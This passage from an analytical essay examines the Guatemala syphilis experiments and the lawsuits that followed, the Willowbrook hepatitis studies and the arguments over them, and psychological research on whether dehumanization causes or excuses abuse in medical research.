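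Poverty and confinement also mattered. Most of the subjects lived under the authority of a commanding officer, a prison governor or a hospital director, and the most invasive experiments took place at the psychiatric hospital, where patients had the least power to refuse. Cutler later wrote that he moved his main work there because the prisoners had become uncooperative. That explanation does not fit the dates, since he had suggested inoculating patients in January 1947 and began doing so only three days after the first syphilis exposure in the prison. Still, the prisoners' resistance shows that not asking for consent had a practical advantage for the researchers, because people who understood what was happening might have refused.

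Distance from American law explains less of why Cutler could do all this than Parran's remark suggests. The Public Health Service inoculated prisoners with syphilis at Sing Sing in New York in the 1950s, so deliberate infection was possible in the United States too. Guatemala offered legal sex work and less risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Working there did not force the researchers to dispense with consent. In June 1947 Cutler proposed openly asking prisoners to volunteer, and Mahoney replied that the budget would stand "almost any fee". The records contain no evidence that anyone then obtained consent.

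Guatemalan officials were willing partners. Funes suggested the project and referred infected women to Cutler, Salvado offered his patients, and the head of the army's medical department, Carlos Tejeda, personally scratched soldiers' arms for the chancroid experiment. In return, the researchers supplied drugs, training and laboratory equipment, and the Public Health Service gave Salvado a fellowship and a paid post. Their cooperation weakens any explanation that relies only on American prejudice against Guatemalans, but prejudice may still have played a part, because a Guatemalan doctor could also look down on an Indigenous prisoner or a psychiatric patient.

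Loose supervision only partly explains the abuses. Cutler had a good deal of freedom, and in September 1947 he went ahead with scraping patients' skin although Mahoney had called the method "drastic". But Mahoney objected on scientific grounds, because he thought the method went so far beyond natural infection that it could not fairly test a preventive wash. Senior officials visited, read reports and continued to support the work. The Commission concluded that the chain of command was clear and that the leadership had failed.

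A more awkward objection to the comparison is that consent at Terre Haute was partly legal protection for the researchers. Richards wanted signed statements proving that the men had volunteered and waiving any claim for damages. James Paullin, president of the American Medical Association, supported the science but voted against the experiment because he feared that "a very unscrupulous lawyer" would get hold of the details and that the waivers would not hold up in court. The Commission accepts that nobody can know how much of such concern for consent was a wish to avoid public disapproval.

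If that was the main motive, the researchers may have respected American prisoners no more than Guatemalan ones. They would resemble Dr Costa in the invented clinic, who stops only when a rule requires it. This reading fits Arnold's letter well, but it fits Moore's refusal to use psychiatric patients less well, since he gave their inability to consent as a sufficient reason in itself. Whatever the doctors privately thought of them, the men at Terre Haute could refuse, and the people in Guatemala had no such protection.

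The most convincing account combines these explanations. Distance and local cooperation removed the outside pressure to obtain consent, and the doctors' low opinion of their subjects made it easier to proceed without it. We cannot tell from the letters whether Cutler would have treated poor white patients in a similarly remote hospital any better.

The Commission found "gross violations of ethics" even by the researchers' own understanding of the standards of the time. It thought they probably chose Guatemala because it was out of public view and beyond the reach of American law. It was more cautious about the role of prejudice, saying only that it was difficult to ignore the possibility that class, ethnic and racial differences had helped to numb the researchers to what they were doing.

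### The victims' lawsuits

The first lawsuit by Guatemalans, filed in 2011, was against the American government. According to Lombardo's *Victims Again*, the court called the experiments "a deeply troubling chapter" in the nation's history but dismissed the case in 2012 because sovereign immunity protected the government from such claims. The Department of Health and Human Services promised about $1.8 million for health programmes in Guatemala and for training in research ethics, but nothing for individual victims. Lombardo, who had worked for the Presidential Commission, found no record that any of this money reached Guatemala.

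In April 2015, 774 people sued Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb for $1 billion, Courthouse News reported in *Guatemalans Blame Johns Hopkins for STD Experiments*. Further claimants brought the total to 842, according to the case summary *Estate of Alvarez v. The Rockefeller Foundation* (2024). Moore and several other members of the panel that approved the project had worked at Johns Hopkins. Parran was a trustee of the Rockefeller Foundation, and Fred Soper, who became director of the Pan American Sanitary Bureau in 1947, was on the foundation's staff. Companies that later became part of Bristol-Myers Squibb had made the penicillin.

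A judge allowed the case to go ahead in January 2019, but much of the evidence soon proved unreliable. According to Lombardo, a former head teacher who had certified that claimants attended a particular school in the 1940s admitted that floods and earthquakes had destroyed the relevant records. A doctor who had tested claimants for syphilis conceded that he had plagiarised his expert report and altered its data. The claimants' lawyers cut the list to fewer than 100 people. The defendants also accused those lawyers of a wrong much like the one in the lawsuit, saying they had sent people on long bus journeys for syphilis tests and then neither told them the results nor offered treatment.

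In April 2022 the trial court ruled for the defendants, finding a "lack of sufficient evidence that Rockefeller was responsible", according to the Rockefeller Foundation's law firm, Dechert (2022). On 20 March 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in favour of the foundation, by then the only remaining defendant. It held that the foundation had neither taken part directly nor controlled what its official did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rockefeller Foundation Not Liable for Human Syphilis Experiments* (2024). Lombardo thinks it extremely unlikely that any court will now award the victims compensation, and argues that Congress should provide a remedy.

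## Willowbrook and children whose prospects were discounted

From 1956, doctors on Staten Island, New York, deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. Unlike Cutler's team, who hid the Guatemala experiments from almost everyone who might object, they published their results in leading medical journals. They had consent from the parents, approval from several official bodies and money from the army. They also explained publicly why they thought the work was right, so we can check their reasoning.

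### A school built for 3,000

Willowbrook State School was a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities, planned for 3,000 residents. The army used its new buildings as a hospital during the Second World War, and afterwards there was pressure to keep them for veterans. Governor Thomas Dewey wrote to ask for them back. His letter spoke of disabled children "who never can become members of society", but also said that the state must care for them with tenderness. Saul Krugman, the paediatrician who later led the hepatitis studies at Willowbrook, quotes the letter in his defence of the studies, *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited* (1986).

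The first children arrived at Willowbrook in 1947, and eventually more than 6,000 people lived there. Most were not toilet trained, and 64 per cent could not feed themselves. In many dormitories the beds stood so close together that staff had to climb over them to reach a child.

Hepatitis, a liver inflammation that several viruses can cause, appeared at the school in 1949. It can turn the skin yellow (jaundice), though many infected children have no symptoms. By the early 1950s, about 25 of every 1,000 children and 40 of every 1,000 adults at Willowbrook developed jaundice each year. The director, Jack Hammond, wrote to about 5,000 parents asking whether they wanted to discuss taking their child home. Twenty-four replied, and two children left.

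In the mid-1950s the school asked Krugman and his colleague Robert Ward to help control its infections. Krugman later wrote that "society had created a problem, but it provided no solution". He and Ward thought they could help with the hepatitis but were not qualified to deal with the overcrowding.

### Infecting the children

The doctors first tested gamma globulin, a preparation of antibodies from donated blood, by giving it to some residents and not others. A large enough dose protected people for seven or eight months. The theologian Paul Ramsey, whose 1970 critique is reprinted with *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971), objected that earlier research had already shown this, so the doctors had withheld a known protection from the comparison group.

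Next the researchers opened an isolation unit for up to 16 newly admitted children at a time. In the early experiments they gave the children gamma globulin and then fed some of them virus from the faeces of infected residents. They started with a dose they expected to cause jaundice in half the children, and later doubled it. They hoped that a child with some protection would have a mild infection and then lasting immunity.

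By the 1960s, 63 residents had developed jaundice twice. One explanation was that two different viruses were circulating. *Infectious Hepatitis* (Krugman, Giles and Hammond, 1967) describes seven trials that tested this idea on children aged three to ten.

The key samples came from one child, whom the paper calls Mir. The researchers had stored serum, the liquid part of the blood, taken just before each of Mir's two attacks. The first sample, MS-1, should have contained the virus that caused the first attack. By the second attack, Mir should have had antibodies against that virus, so if the second sample, MS-2, infected anyone, it probably contained a different virus. The researchers tested both samples on other children.

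| Trial | What the researchers gave | Children infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. September 1964 | Mixed serum by mouth to 11 of 13 new children | 10 of the 11 |
| 2. March 1965 | The same serum by injection to 10 of those 13 | 6 of the 10, including 4 for the second time |
| 3. November 1965 | MS-1 by injection to 8 of 14 new children | 7 of the 8, and all 6 of the others |
| 4. August 1965 | MS-2 by injection to 9 of 14 new children | 7 of the 9, and 2 of the 5 others |
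| 5. February 1966 | MS-2 by mouth to 6 of 9 new children, then gamma globulin | 5 of the 6 |
| 6. May 1966 | MS-2 by mouth to 6 new children, without gamma globulin | 5 of the 6 |
| 7. March 1966 | MS-1 by injection to 8 children from trial 3 and 8 from trial 4 | None from trial 3; 5 of the 6 who had already had MS-2 |

MS-1 took about five weeks to show up in blood tests, spread easily, and left children immune to a second dose. MS-2 took about eight weeks, spread less easily, and gave no protection against MS-1. MS-1 matched what doctors now call hepatitis A, and MS-2 matched hepatitis B.

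By 1967 the team had infected about 250 children. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) puts the number who took part in the Willowbrook hepatitis studies at more than 700, though not all received the virus.

The work usefully showed that hepatitis B could spread by mouth and close contact, when most doctors thought it needed a needle or a transfusion. Krugman's team also found that antibodies against hepatitis B could prevent the disease, and that serum boiled to kill the virus could act as a crude vaccine. But *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B*, a history of the subject, says the studies did not bring the breakthrough that doctors urgently needed. That breakthrough began when Baruch Blumberg, who was looking for inherited differences in blood proteins, found the "Australia antigen", which turned out to be part of the hepatitis B virus. Researchers then used Willowbrook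 samples to confirm the connection.

### Krugman's four reasons and Edsall's defence

In April 1971 a doctor named Stephen Goldby wrote to *The Lancet* that the Willowbrook studies were unjustifiable, however important the results. Henry Beecher had criticised them in 1966, but they had attracted surprisingly little attention before Goldby's letter, according to *The Willowbrook experiment* (Wilson, 1971).

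Krugman replied with four reasons for infecting new arrivals. He argued that the children were bound to be exposed to the same strains anyway, and that the special unit would protect them from the school's other diseases, such as shigellosis, a form of dysentery. He also argued that they would probably be infected without showing symptoms and then become immune, and that only children whose parents had given informed consent would take part.

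Geoffrey Edsall, another doctor, made the case more forcefully. Virtually every patient at Willowbrook caught hepatitis sooner or later, he wrote, so a controlled infection at a known time was better than an uncontrolled one. He argued that the children ran no more risk than they would have anyway and generally got better medical care, and that their parents and doctors expected the research to help similar children in future. The World Medical Association had drafted a rule against experiments on children in institutions who were not in the care of relatives. Edsall thought its drafters had failed to think the problem through, and that the rule would have hurt the children it was meant to protect.

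The history of measles at Willowbrook strongly supports this argument. An epidemic there killed 60 children in 1960. Krugman's team tested a new measles vaccine at the school, and by 1971 it had not had a case for eight years. A ban on research in institutions may leave residents to keep dying of diseases that spread there.

Goldby's test would not have stopped the measles work, however, because he asked whether an experiment could benefit the individual child, and a vaccine can. He was too quick to say that the hepatitis experiments could not, since the seventh trial suggests that infection gave children immunity to hepatitis A. But that immunity was useful only if the child would have been exposed to the virus anyway. Some injections offered no such benefit. In the seventh trial, the doctors gave eight children a second dose of MS-1 to test whether they were immune, and a child who is already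 immune gains nothing from another dose.

### Whether infection was inevitable

M. H. Pappworth, a British critic of human experiments, answered in *The Lancet* that gamma globulin had already cut hepatitis at the school by more than 80 per cent. Krugman and colleagues had reported a reduction of about 85 per cent, but only for hepatitis with jaundice. They said gamma globulin made the disease milder but did not stop the virus from spreading. So Krugman may have been right that nearly every child would be infected, but the children would not necessarily have become visibly ill. In the seven trials, 16 of the 56 infections caused jaundice, and the paper reports the use of gamma globulin in only one trial.

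Pappworth said the gamma globulin programme had run for most of the previous 15 years, whereas Ramsey dated routine use for new patients to September 1966. Either date is a problem for Krugman. If Pappworth was right, many children on the ordinary wards already had some protection, so staying out of the experiment was less dangerous than it sounded. If Ramsey was right, the wards were dangerous partly because new children were not routinely getting a treatment the doctors had tested years before.

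Ramsey also asked why nobody had tried to get rid of the infection. The school had 18 residential buildings on about 400 acres, and he thought it could have housed new children elsewhere while staff cleared the virus from one building at a time. This might have failed, given how easily hepatitis A spreads among children who aren't toilet trained. But Ramsey found no sign in the published papers that anyone had tried it, and Krugman's later account mentions only efforts to reduce overcrowding.

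The claim that infection was inevitable was false for some children. In late 1964 Willowbrook stopped taking new residents because it was full, but the hepatitis unit continued to admit them. Children admitted through the unit then would otherwise have stayed on the waiting list and not been exposed to Willowbrook's virus. Some of them might have entered the school later and caught hepatitis there, but nobody could know that when the doctors infected them.

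### Whether the unit was safer and the disease mild

The isolation unit was probably safer than an ordinary ward in most respects, because it had more staff and kept out dysentery and other infections. But a child could have had the extra staff and the isolation without being given the virus, and would have been better off than the children on the ward or in the experiment.

The researchers might reply that nobody would have paid for such a unit without the experiments. That is quite likely, since the army was funding hepatitis research, not better care. But then the children were given decent care in exchange for taking part in the research, when they had a claim to it whether they took part or not.

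Hepatitis B looked milder in children than in adults, but it was more likely to become chronic in them, and chronic infection can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. Bunk's *The Horrors of Hepatitis Research* cites American government figures that 2 to 6 per cent of infected adults develop chronic hepatitis B, compared with 30 per cent of those under 19. The children in the seven trials gained weight, and their jaundice lasted five days on average, but the paper reports their weight over only 25 to 30 weeks, and the main danger of hepatitis B comes much later.

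Krugman could not have known all this in 1956, when he thought he was dealing only with hepatitis A. But by 1966 his team knew they had little experience with MS-2, so they gave gamma globulin as a precaution in the fifth trial. Ninety-nine days later, when blood tests had detected only two of that trial's five infections, they began the sixth trial without gamma globulin. Ramsey had argued that infecting a child always carries undiscovered risks, and this was true of hepatitis B.

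### Parents, staff and consent

Krugman's team took more care over consent than most researchers of the time. At first they wrote to parents or interviewed them. Later, a social worker spoke to parents first. Those who were interested then came to the school in groups of six to eight, toured the unit and asked questions. Parents had about two weeks to decide and could consult their own doctor. The team did not enroll children without parents or children in the state's care.

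Pappworth disliked the group meetings because one enthusiast could sway parents who did not want to seem difficult. Krugman thought the meetings helped because shy parents could hear the answers to other people's questions. Both effects are plausible, and the meetings were not the main problem.

The letters that parents received after admissions closed were a more serious problem. One said the school had no room and their child would go on a waiting list. Another, sometimes only a week later, said the hepatitis unit had a few vacancies. Ramsey accepted that the timing was accidental, but thought these parents were under greater pressure than a prisoner offered parole. Mead Jasperse and Kelly also cite a history of Willowbrook that found reason to think parents believed consent would move their child up the list. A parent could understand every risk and still agree only because there was no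 other way to get their child a place.

Ramsey pointed out that nearly 1,000 adults worked at Willowbrook, where they too were exposed to the virus, and could have consented for themselves. Yet the published papers mention no attempt to recruit them. Krugman had a medical reason to prefer children, because hepatitis A is usually worse in adults. Ramsey replied that researchers must reduce risk, but not by replacing people who can consent with people who cannot. He also noted that staff began receiving routine gamma globulin before the children did. The greater danger to adults might explain this too, but protecting the staff shows that the doctors did not think everyone at Willowbrook had to accept hepatitis.

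The committees that approved the work offered little protection. The 1967 paper lists the university's committee on human experimentation among them, but Krugman later wrote that this committee was formed in February 1967, a month after the last of the seven trials ended. Until then, the medical school's executive faculty had reviewed the work. According to the paper, the team followed the World Medical Association's draft code, including the rule about children in institutions. The team evidently thought that this rule did not cover children whose parents could still sign a consent form.

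### How a bad starting point makes harm look small

Krugman and his colleagues did not call these children non-persons. Joan Giles, who worked in the unit for 17 years, compared the team to a farmer who pulls up seedlings to replant them in better soil. In 1967 a parents' group gave the researchers a plaque for humanitarian work. The doctors did not deny that hepatitis could hurt the children, and in his four reasons Krugman did not give their suffering less weight than anyone else's.

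The argument counts only the harm that the experiment adds to what the child already faced. Suppose hepatitis does a child 10 units of harm, and the child has a 90 per cent chance of catching it on the ward. The child already faces 9 units on average, so a doctor who deliberately infects the child seems to add only 1. Better nursing might easily outweigh that. The doctor can therefore give the harm to the child its full weight and still conclude that the experiment is harmless or even kind.

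The arithmetic depends on nobody being able to change the 90 per cent, but at Willowbrook the state could have built more space or hired more staff, and the doctors could have given every new child gamma globulin. Treating the danger on the wards as a fact of nature turned the state's neglect into an argument for the experiment. On this reasoning, the worse the state treated the children, the more a researcher could do to them without appearing to add any harm. The claim that the Tuskegee study was a "study in nature" had the same flaw.

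This differs from discounting in the strict sense, although the state may have discounted the children long before Krugman arrived. Dewey's remark that they could never become members of society suggests low expectations, and overcrowding on this scale suggests that officials gave the children's welfare little weight. Krugman insisted that their disability mattered only because it had put them in a place where hepatitis was common. Even if he was right, society had put them there because they were disabled, and the conditions there made the experiment look acceptable.

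Ramsey wondered whether doctors would have accepted the epidemic so readily in an orphanage for children without disabilities, or on a floor of private patients. His question has no certain answer. Private patients would probably have had relatives and lawyers demanding that the hospital stop the outbreak. Orphans might have had no one to do this, so they are the better comparison for judging whether disability itself mattered.

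Researchers in Jerusalem made a similar argument in the same period, when they infected blind children with trachoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that they chose these children because the main complication could not affect them, but trachoma still hurts a blind child's eyes.

The argument is not always a bad one. Solbakk and colleagues found that supporters of infecting volunteers with Covid-19 in 2020 gave much the same reasons as Krugman, including the risk that the volunteers would catch it anyway. Solbakk and colleagues opposed those trials because doctors had no reliable treatment and knew little about the long-term effects. But unlike at Willowbrook, researchers could not have ended the pandemic by hiring more nurses, and the volunteers were healthy adults who could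 decide for themselves whether to take part.

### Thirty years of hepatitis experiments

The historian Sydney Halpern showed in her 2021 book *Dangerous Medicine* that Willowbrook was part of a much larger American programme. According to the review *Dangerous Medicine by Sydney A. Halpern*, the programme began in 1943 after a yellow fever vaccine gave soldiers hepatitis. Over about 30 years, researchers enrolled more than 3,700 people, including over 800 children. Bunk reports Halpern's estimate that they gave more than 1,000 people blood-borne forms of hepatitis.

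Many early subjects of hepatitis research were conscientious objectors, who refused to fight but agreed to other national service. The Hastings Center's *They Volunteered to Get Hepatitis* describes 27 of them in New Haven in 1945. Doctors told them that about one case in 1,000 was fatal, then gave them the virus by injection or in a chocolate shake. In a second round, ten became ill enough to be hospitalized. When the men learned that researchers were also using prisoners and psychiatric patients, they objected vehemently, because they believed those people could not give meaningful informed consent. They raised this objection a decade before the Willowbrook experiments began.

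After the war, researchers relied almost entirely on people in institutions. At least one of the wartime subjects had died, and four prisoners died in experiments during the 1950s. The reasons for using each group varied. Cohen (2023), in a review also called *Dangerous Medicine*, writes that society expected prisoners and conscientious objectors to volunteer their health because they were not otherwise doing their duty as Americans. That expectation could not apply to a disabled five-year-old, and the Willowbrook researchers instead said that the children would catch hepatitis anyway, which could hardly have justified giving it to the men in New Haven. All these groups lived in institutional settings, where researchers could isolate them, watch them for months and take their blood every week.

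Some parents later took infected children out of Willowbrook and tried to enrol them in ordinary schools, but the schools said the children were a risk to others. As far as Halpern knows, nobody has followed up the people in these experiments to learn the long-term effects of the infections.

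## Whether the classification caused the abuse or excused it

In each of the five cases, researchers used people whom their society already looked down on. The usual explanation treats this low standing as a cause of the abuse. It has three premises:

1. The researchers saw their victims as less than human.
2. Seeing them this way weakened the restraint that normally stops people from harming others.
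3. Without it, the experiments would not have happened.

Each premise could be false on its own. A doctor might sincerely believe that a prisoner is subhuman and still have been willing to experiment on anyone. Or he might want the data first and call the prisoner subhuman only later, as an excuse when he has to justify himself. The premises also leave out the possibility that a classification puts people in a prison or an asylum, where a doctor has access to them whatever he thinks of them.

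### Theories of how restraint fails

The psychologist Herbert Kelman set out the second premise in *Violence without Moral Restraint* (1973), a paper on massacres such as the one American soldiers committed at My Lai in Vietnam. Kelman thought it more useful to ask why the killers' usual restraint had failed than what had driven them to kill. He described three processes that weaken this restraint. Authorization lets people feel that someone above them has taken responsibility. Routinization breaks the work into small tasks, so that nobody has to decide whether to kill. Dehumanization strips victims of their individual identity and of any bond with the people harming them. Only dehumanization depends on how anyone sees the victim, so the military police officer who sent four men to Unit 731 and "only filed the papers" could have done so without having any opinion of them.

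Albert Bandura, another psychologist, listed dehumanization as one of eight ways people switch off the self-reproach they would normally feel. He called this moral disengagement. People may also use a euphemism, blame the victim, pass the responsibility to a superior or compare the harm with something worse. The Tuskegee doctors used a euphemism when they advertised a spinal tap as "special free treatment", and the Willowbrook team compared its unit with a more dangerous ward.

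Opotow's moral exclusion does not require dehumanization. Haslam distinguishes an animal-like form of dehumanization, which denies people the qualities thought to separate humans from animals, such as rationality, civility and moral sense, from a machine-like form, which denies them warmth, emotional depth and agency. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith makes the boldest claim, that dehumanizers mean what they say. They accept that the victim looks human but believe that he has a subhuman essence. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) quotes Smith's description of dehumanization as "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence". A lubricant helps a machine run but does not start it, so even Smith's phrase supports the second premise better than the third.

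### Experiments on dehumanizing language

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested the second premise in 1975. They asked 72 male students to supervise groups of strangers and punish bad decisions with electric shocks at ten possible intensities. The shocks were fake, but the students did not know that. Some students overheard an assistant call the group perceptive and understanding, some heard it called an "animalistic, rotten bunch", and some heard neither. The students who heard the group called animalistic gave the harshest shocks.

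The word "rotten" is a problem, because people may punish a group more after hearing that it is nasty, without thinking it any less human. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, tried to separate the effect of thinking a group nasty from that of thinking it less human. In their first study, 208 people in Britain read complaints about two invented political parties. The complaints were closely matched, except that those about one party also called its members rats, snakes or cockroaches. Readers were more willing to harm that party and thought worse of its members, but did not think they had fewer of the traits that only humans have. The harms were mild, such as signing a petition to dissolve the party, so the result may not carry over to surgical experiments.

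*Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports a similar result from six preregistered studies. The researchers first confirmed an older finding that people who attribute fewer human traits to criminals want harsher punishments for them. They then found that the unpleasantness of the traits explained this link better than dehumanization did.

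The largest recent study, *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. When the analysis included both at once, dehumanization still predicted support for violence and dislike no longer did. But most of the older studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, which is a weak measure of hatred.

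Landry and colleagues surveyed 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample, even after accounting for hatred, disgust and beliefs that the other group was immoral or stupid. They also asked 1,180 people who had rated the other group at 70 or less out of 100 for humanness whether they meant it. 59 per cent said they did, and the rest said they were expressing some other attitude. In a final experiment with 753 Americans, they used an intervention designed to reduce dehumanization, and concluded that dehumanization can promote support for violence as well as accompany it.

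These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Enock and Over asked which traits a group has, while Landry and colleagues asked outright how human it is. Someone can call his enemies arrogant and corrupt, which only humans can be, and still rate them as less than fully human. I put more weight on the direct question because it is closer to what the Nazis and the staff at Pingfang said about their victims. But the direct question still measures approval of violence rather than violence itself, which Landry and colleagues call a key limitation.

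The other difficulty is that dehumanization seems to be common. According to the University of Minnesota's *Jeffry Simpson on the Perpetration of Dehumanization*, a review of 96 studies published from 2021 to 2025 found that people commonly dehumanize outsiders regardless of context. If so, dehumanization alone cannot be enough to produce an atrocity, since most people who dehumanize others never hurt anyone.

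### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Doctors in the five cases mostly harmed people to get something, such as a malaria treatment or a table of survival times, and not usually to take revenge. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that dehumanization matters when people harm others for gain, but not when they harm them as punishment. Someone who wants money or data only has to stop caring about the victim, which is easier if he sees the victim as less than human, while someone who wants to punish a criminal needs to see him as human, because he wants the criminal to deserve the pain and understand it.

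In one of their five experiments, 187 Americans rated either harms that serve a purpose or harms that people tend to see as deserved. Those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of 0.39). There was no such correlation between seeing less of a mind in murderers and enemy soldiers and approving of executing or killing them.

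Another experiment asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb. Half imagined doing it for $2 million, and the other half as punishment for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that the stranger was a man, and others that he was John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to do it for money was 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. The description made almost no difference when the injury was a punishment.

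This supports the second premise, with some reservations. The contrast between the two motives fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in that experiment. Calling someone "a man" is also a very mild form of dehumanization, closer to giving a prisoner a number than to calling him a log. And people were already fairly willing to break John's thumb for $2 million. His name and character lowered the average by less than a point, so the money explained much of their willingness.

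The distinction also helps with the defence at Nuremberg that the victims were condemned criminals. That defence treats them as responsible adults who deserved their sentences, which is nearly the opposite of calling them animals. A doctor could use both, but they excuse him in different ways.

Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have reduced the public's sympathy more than they fueled officials' hatred. Something similar could be true of medicine. Rascher needed colleagues who would listen to a talk about men freezing to death and do nothing about it. No experiment has tested this on doctors, but dehumanization explains an audience's indifference more easily than it explains the decision to build a pressure chamber.

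### Harm that comes before the label

There is also evidence that people think less of a victim's mind because they are using the victim. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian et al., 2012) reports three studies of meat-eaters. Participants credited animals they considered edible with fewer mental capacities, and played down the minds of cows and sheep when reminded that the animals would suffer for meat. Expecting to eat meat soon also led participants to attribute less of a mind to animals, which eased their discomfort.

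Rai and colleagues found something similar with human victims. They asked some people to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10, and asked others only to imagine the stranger. The first group rated the stranger 3.91 on a five-point scale of human capacities, compared with 4.46 in the second group. The effect might be much larger for a bacteriologist whose career benefited from harming his subjects.

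But the effect does not always appear. Earlier studies had reported that people deny victims complex human emotions, such as guilt or hope, when they feel their own group did the harm. Some of those studies used small samples or relied on differences that were not statistically significant. In *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again in three preregistered studies. In the first, 252 people in Britain read about Lagos. One group read that climate change was hurting its residents and that Britons were partly to blame, a second read that oil companies were, and a third read nothing about harm. Those who felt responsible did not deny the residents human emotions. Participants in both harm groups thought the residents felt worse, which is reasonable. But sharing the blame for climate change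 is very different from cutting someone open, so we can learn little from this result about whether surgeons need an excuse.

In the letters from the five cases, the labels appear at different times. With Rascher and Cutler, the need for subjects came before the recorded remarks about those subjects, though the prejudice behind the remarks may have been much older. At Tuskegee, the belief in a racial difference came decades before the study, and without that belief Moore would have had much less reason to think the study valuable.

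Australian researchers studying dengue fever in the early twentieth century also turned to a local asylum. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *History of Human Challenge Studies*, quote their complaint of "unexpected difficulty of obtaining volunteers", despite offering a considerable sum. The quotation is evidence that the researchers were short of volunteers, but we can't tell from it what they thought of the asylum's patients.

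### Nazi propaganda before and after July 1941

Changes in what the killers' side wrote over time can help show whether dehumanization comes before mass killing or follows it. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) took 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, translated into English, and extracted about 57,000 words of passages on Jews. They counted words for two kinds of mental capacity, experience (such as "hurt" and "enjoy") and agency (such as "plan" and "think"). They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in the east.

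Before July 1941, the share of experience words in passages about Jews slowly fell. It rose in other passages from the same documents, so a general change in Nazi prose doesn't explain the fall. This fits the view that propagandists first stopped presenting Jews as people who could feel. After July 1941, agency words became more common. Landry, Orr and Mere suggest that writers began portraying Jews as cunning enemies, perhaps to give the men doing the shooting a justification they could accept.

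The second finding is weaker than it looks, because agency words jumped by almost the same amount in passages that had nothing to do with Jews. The war may have made everybody's language more strategic. Also, only 30 of the more than 160 months before July 1941 had enough text to count, and the effects were small. The paper calls its results suggestive, which seems right.

Even a perfect count would show what propagandists wrote about Jews, not what doctors believed about their subjects, many of whom were not Jewish.

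### Critics who think the victims had to be human

Several writers doubt that perpetrators see their victims as less than human. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that people who humiliate prisoners or make them watch other prisoners die must recognise them as human, since nobody treats rats this way. In 2010, Johannes Lang made a related argument about the Nazi camps, and the psychologist Paul Bloom brought the criticism to a wider public in the *New Yorker* in 2017. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), Manne also thinks the dehumanisation theory overstates how far recognising people as human disposes us to treat them decently.

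Over collected these doubts and added her own. Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites, but often in the same text it also called them swindlers and traitors, and a parasite cannot betray anyone. Comparisons with animals need not be hostile, since American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Over also denies that beings are in danger because they seem less than human. Parents look after babies devotedly without thinking them rational or refined, and Hitler adored his dogs. She thinks animal names serve mainly as insults that make a group seem disgusting, low or threatening.

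Smith replied to Manne in Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?* (2019). He accepts that dehumanizers acknowledge their victims' humanity, but says people can hold contradictory beliefs. His example is a Romanian woman who took part in a deadly attack on her Roma neighbours in 1993. She told a reporter that it would have been better to burn more of the people, then that Gypsies were not really people, then that they were criminals, then that they were vermin. Two of these remarks treat the Roma as human and two do not, and it would be odd to insist that only one pair was sincere.

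Smith is probably right about her, but his answer makes claims of dehumanization hard to test. If calling someone vermin counts as evidence of dehumanization, and calling him a criminal does not count as evidence against it, it is hard to see what a perpetrator could say that would.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) objected in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over had attacked a straw man. They hold that dehumanization means seeing people as lacking humanness to some degree, so it can coexist with recognising them as people. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) agreed in *Commentary on Over (2021)* that her challenges were exaggerated, but thought her positive suggestions raised questions the field needed. Vaes and colleagues (2026) go further and describe dehumanization as a blurring of the different ways the brain processes people and objects. That definition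 may suit brain-imaging research, but it doesn't tell historians what evidence to look for in letters.

Treating dehumanization as a matter of degree makes the first premise much easier to accept but weakens the third. A mild lack of regard for outsiders is too common to explain why one doctor froze prisoners while another, with much the same prejudices, spent the war practicing ordinary medicine.

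The critics' favourite point also applies less well to medicine. Rascher and the staff at Pingfang knew that they were using human bodies, but they could know this without recognising the victims as people with a moral claim on them. The victims' usefulness as human subjects therefore doesn't show that the researchers gave their interests full weight.

### Dissonance among Unit 731's doctors

Yang (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance, Social Psychology, and Unit 731*, a prize-winning undergraduate paper, applies the critics' case to Japan. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and behaviour conflict, and they can relieve it by changing either one. In Yang's account, the doctors at Pingfang believed it was wrong to harm people but continued the experiments, so they told themselves that the prisoners were logs, though deep down they knew this was false. Yang attributes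 their actions to ambition, curiosity, obedience to Ishii and the wish to fit in.

Yang has some good evidence for these other motives. Veterans of the programme later took senior posts in universities and drug companies. Ken Yuasa, an army surgeon who had hoped to serve a village with no doctor, took part in vivisections of Chinese captives. He recalled that anyone who "made a disagreeable face" risked being called a traitor, and that his parents and siblings would have suffered for it too. Fear for one's family can lead a person to take part in such abuse without believing that the victims are "logs".

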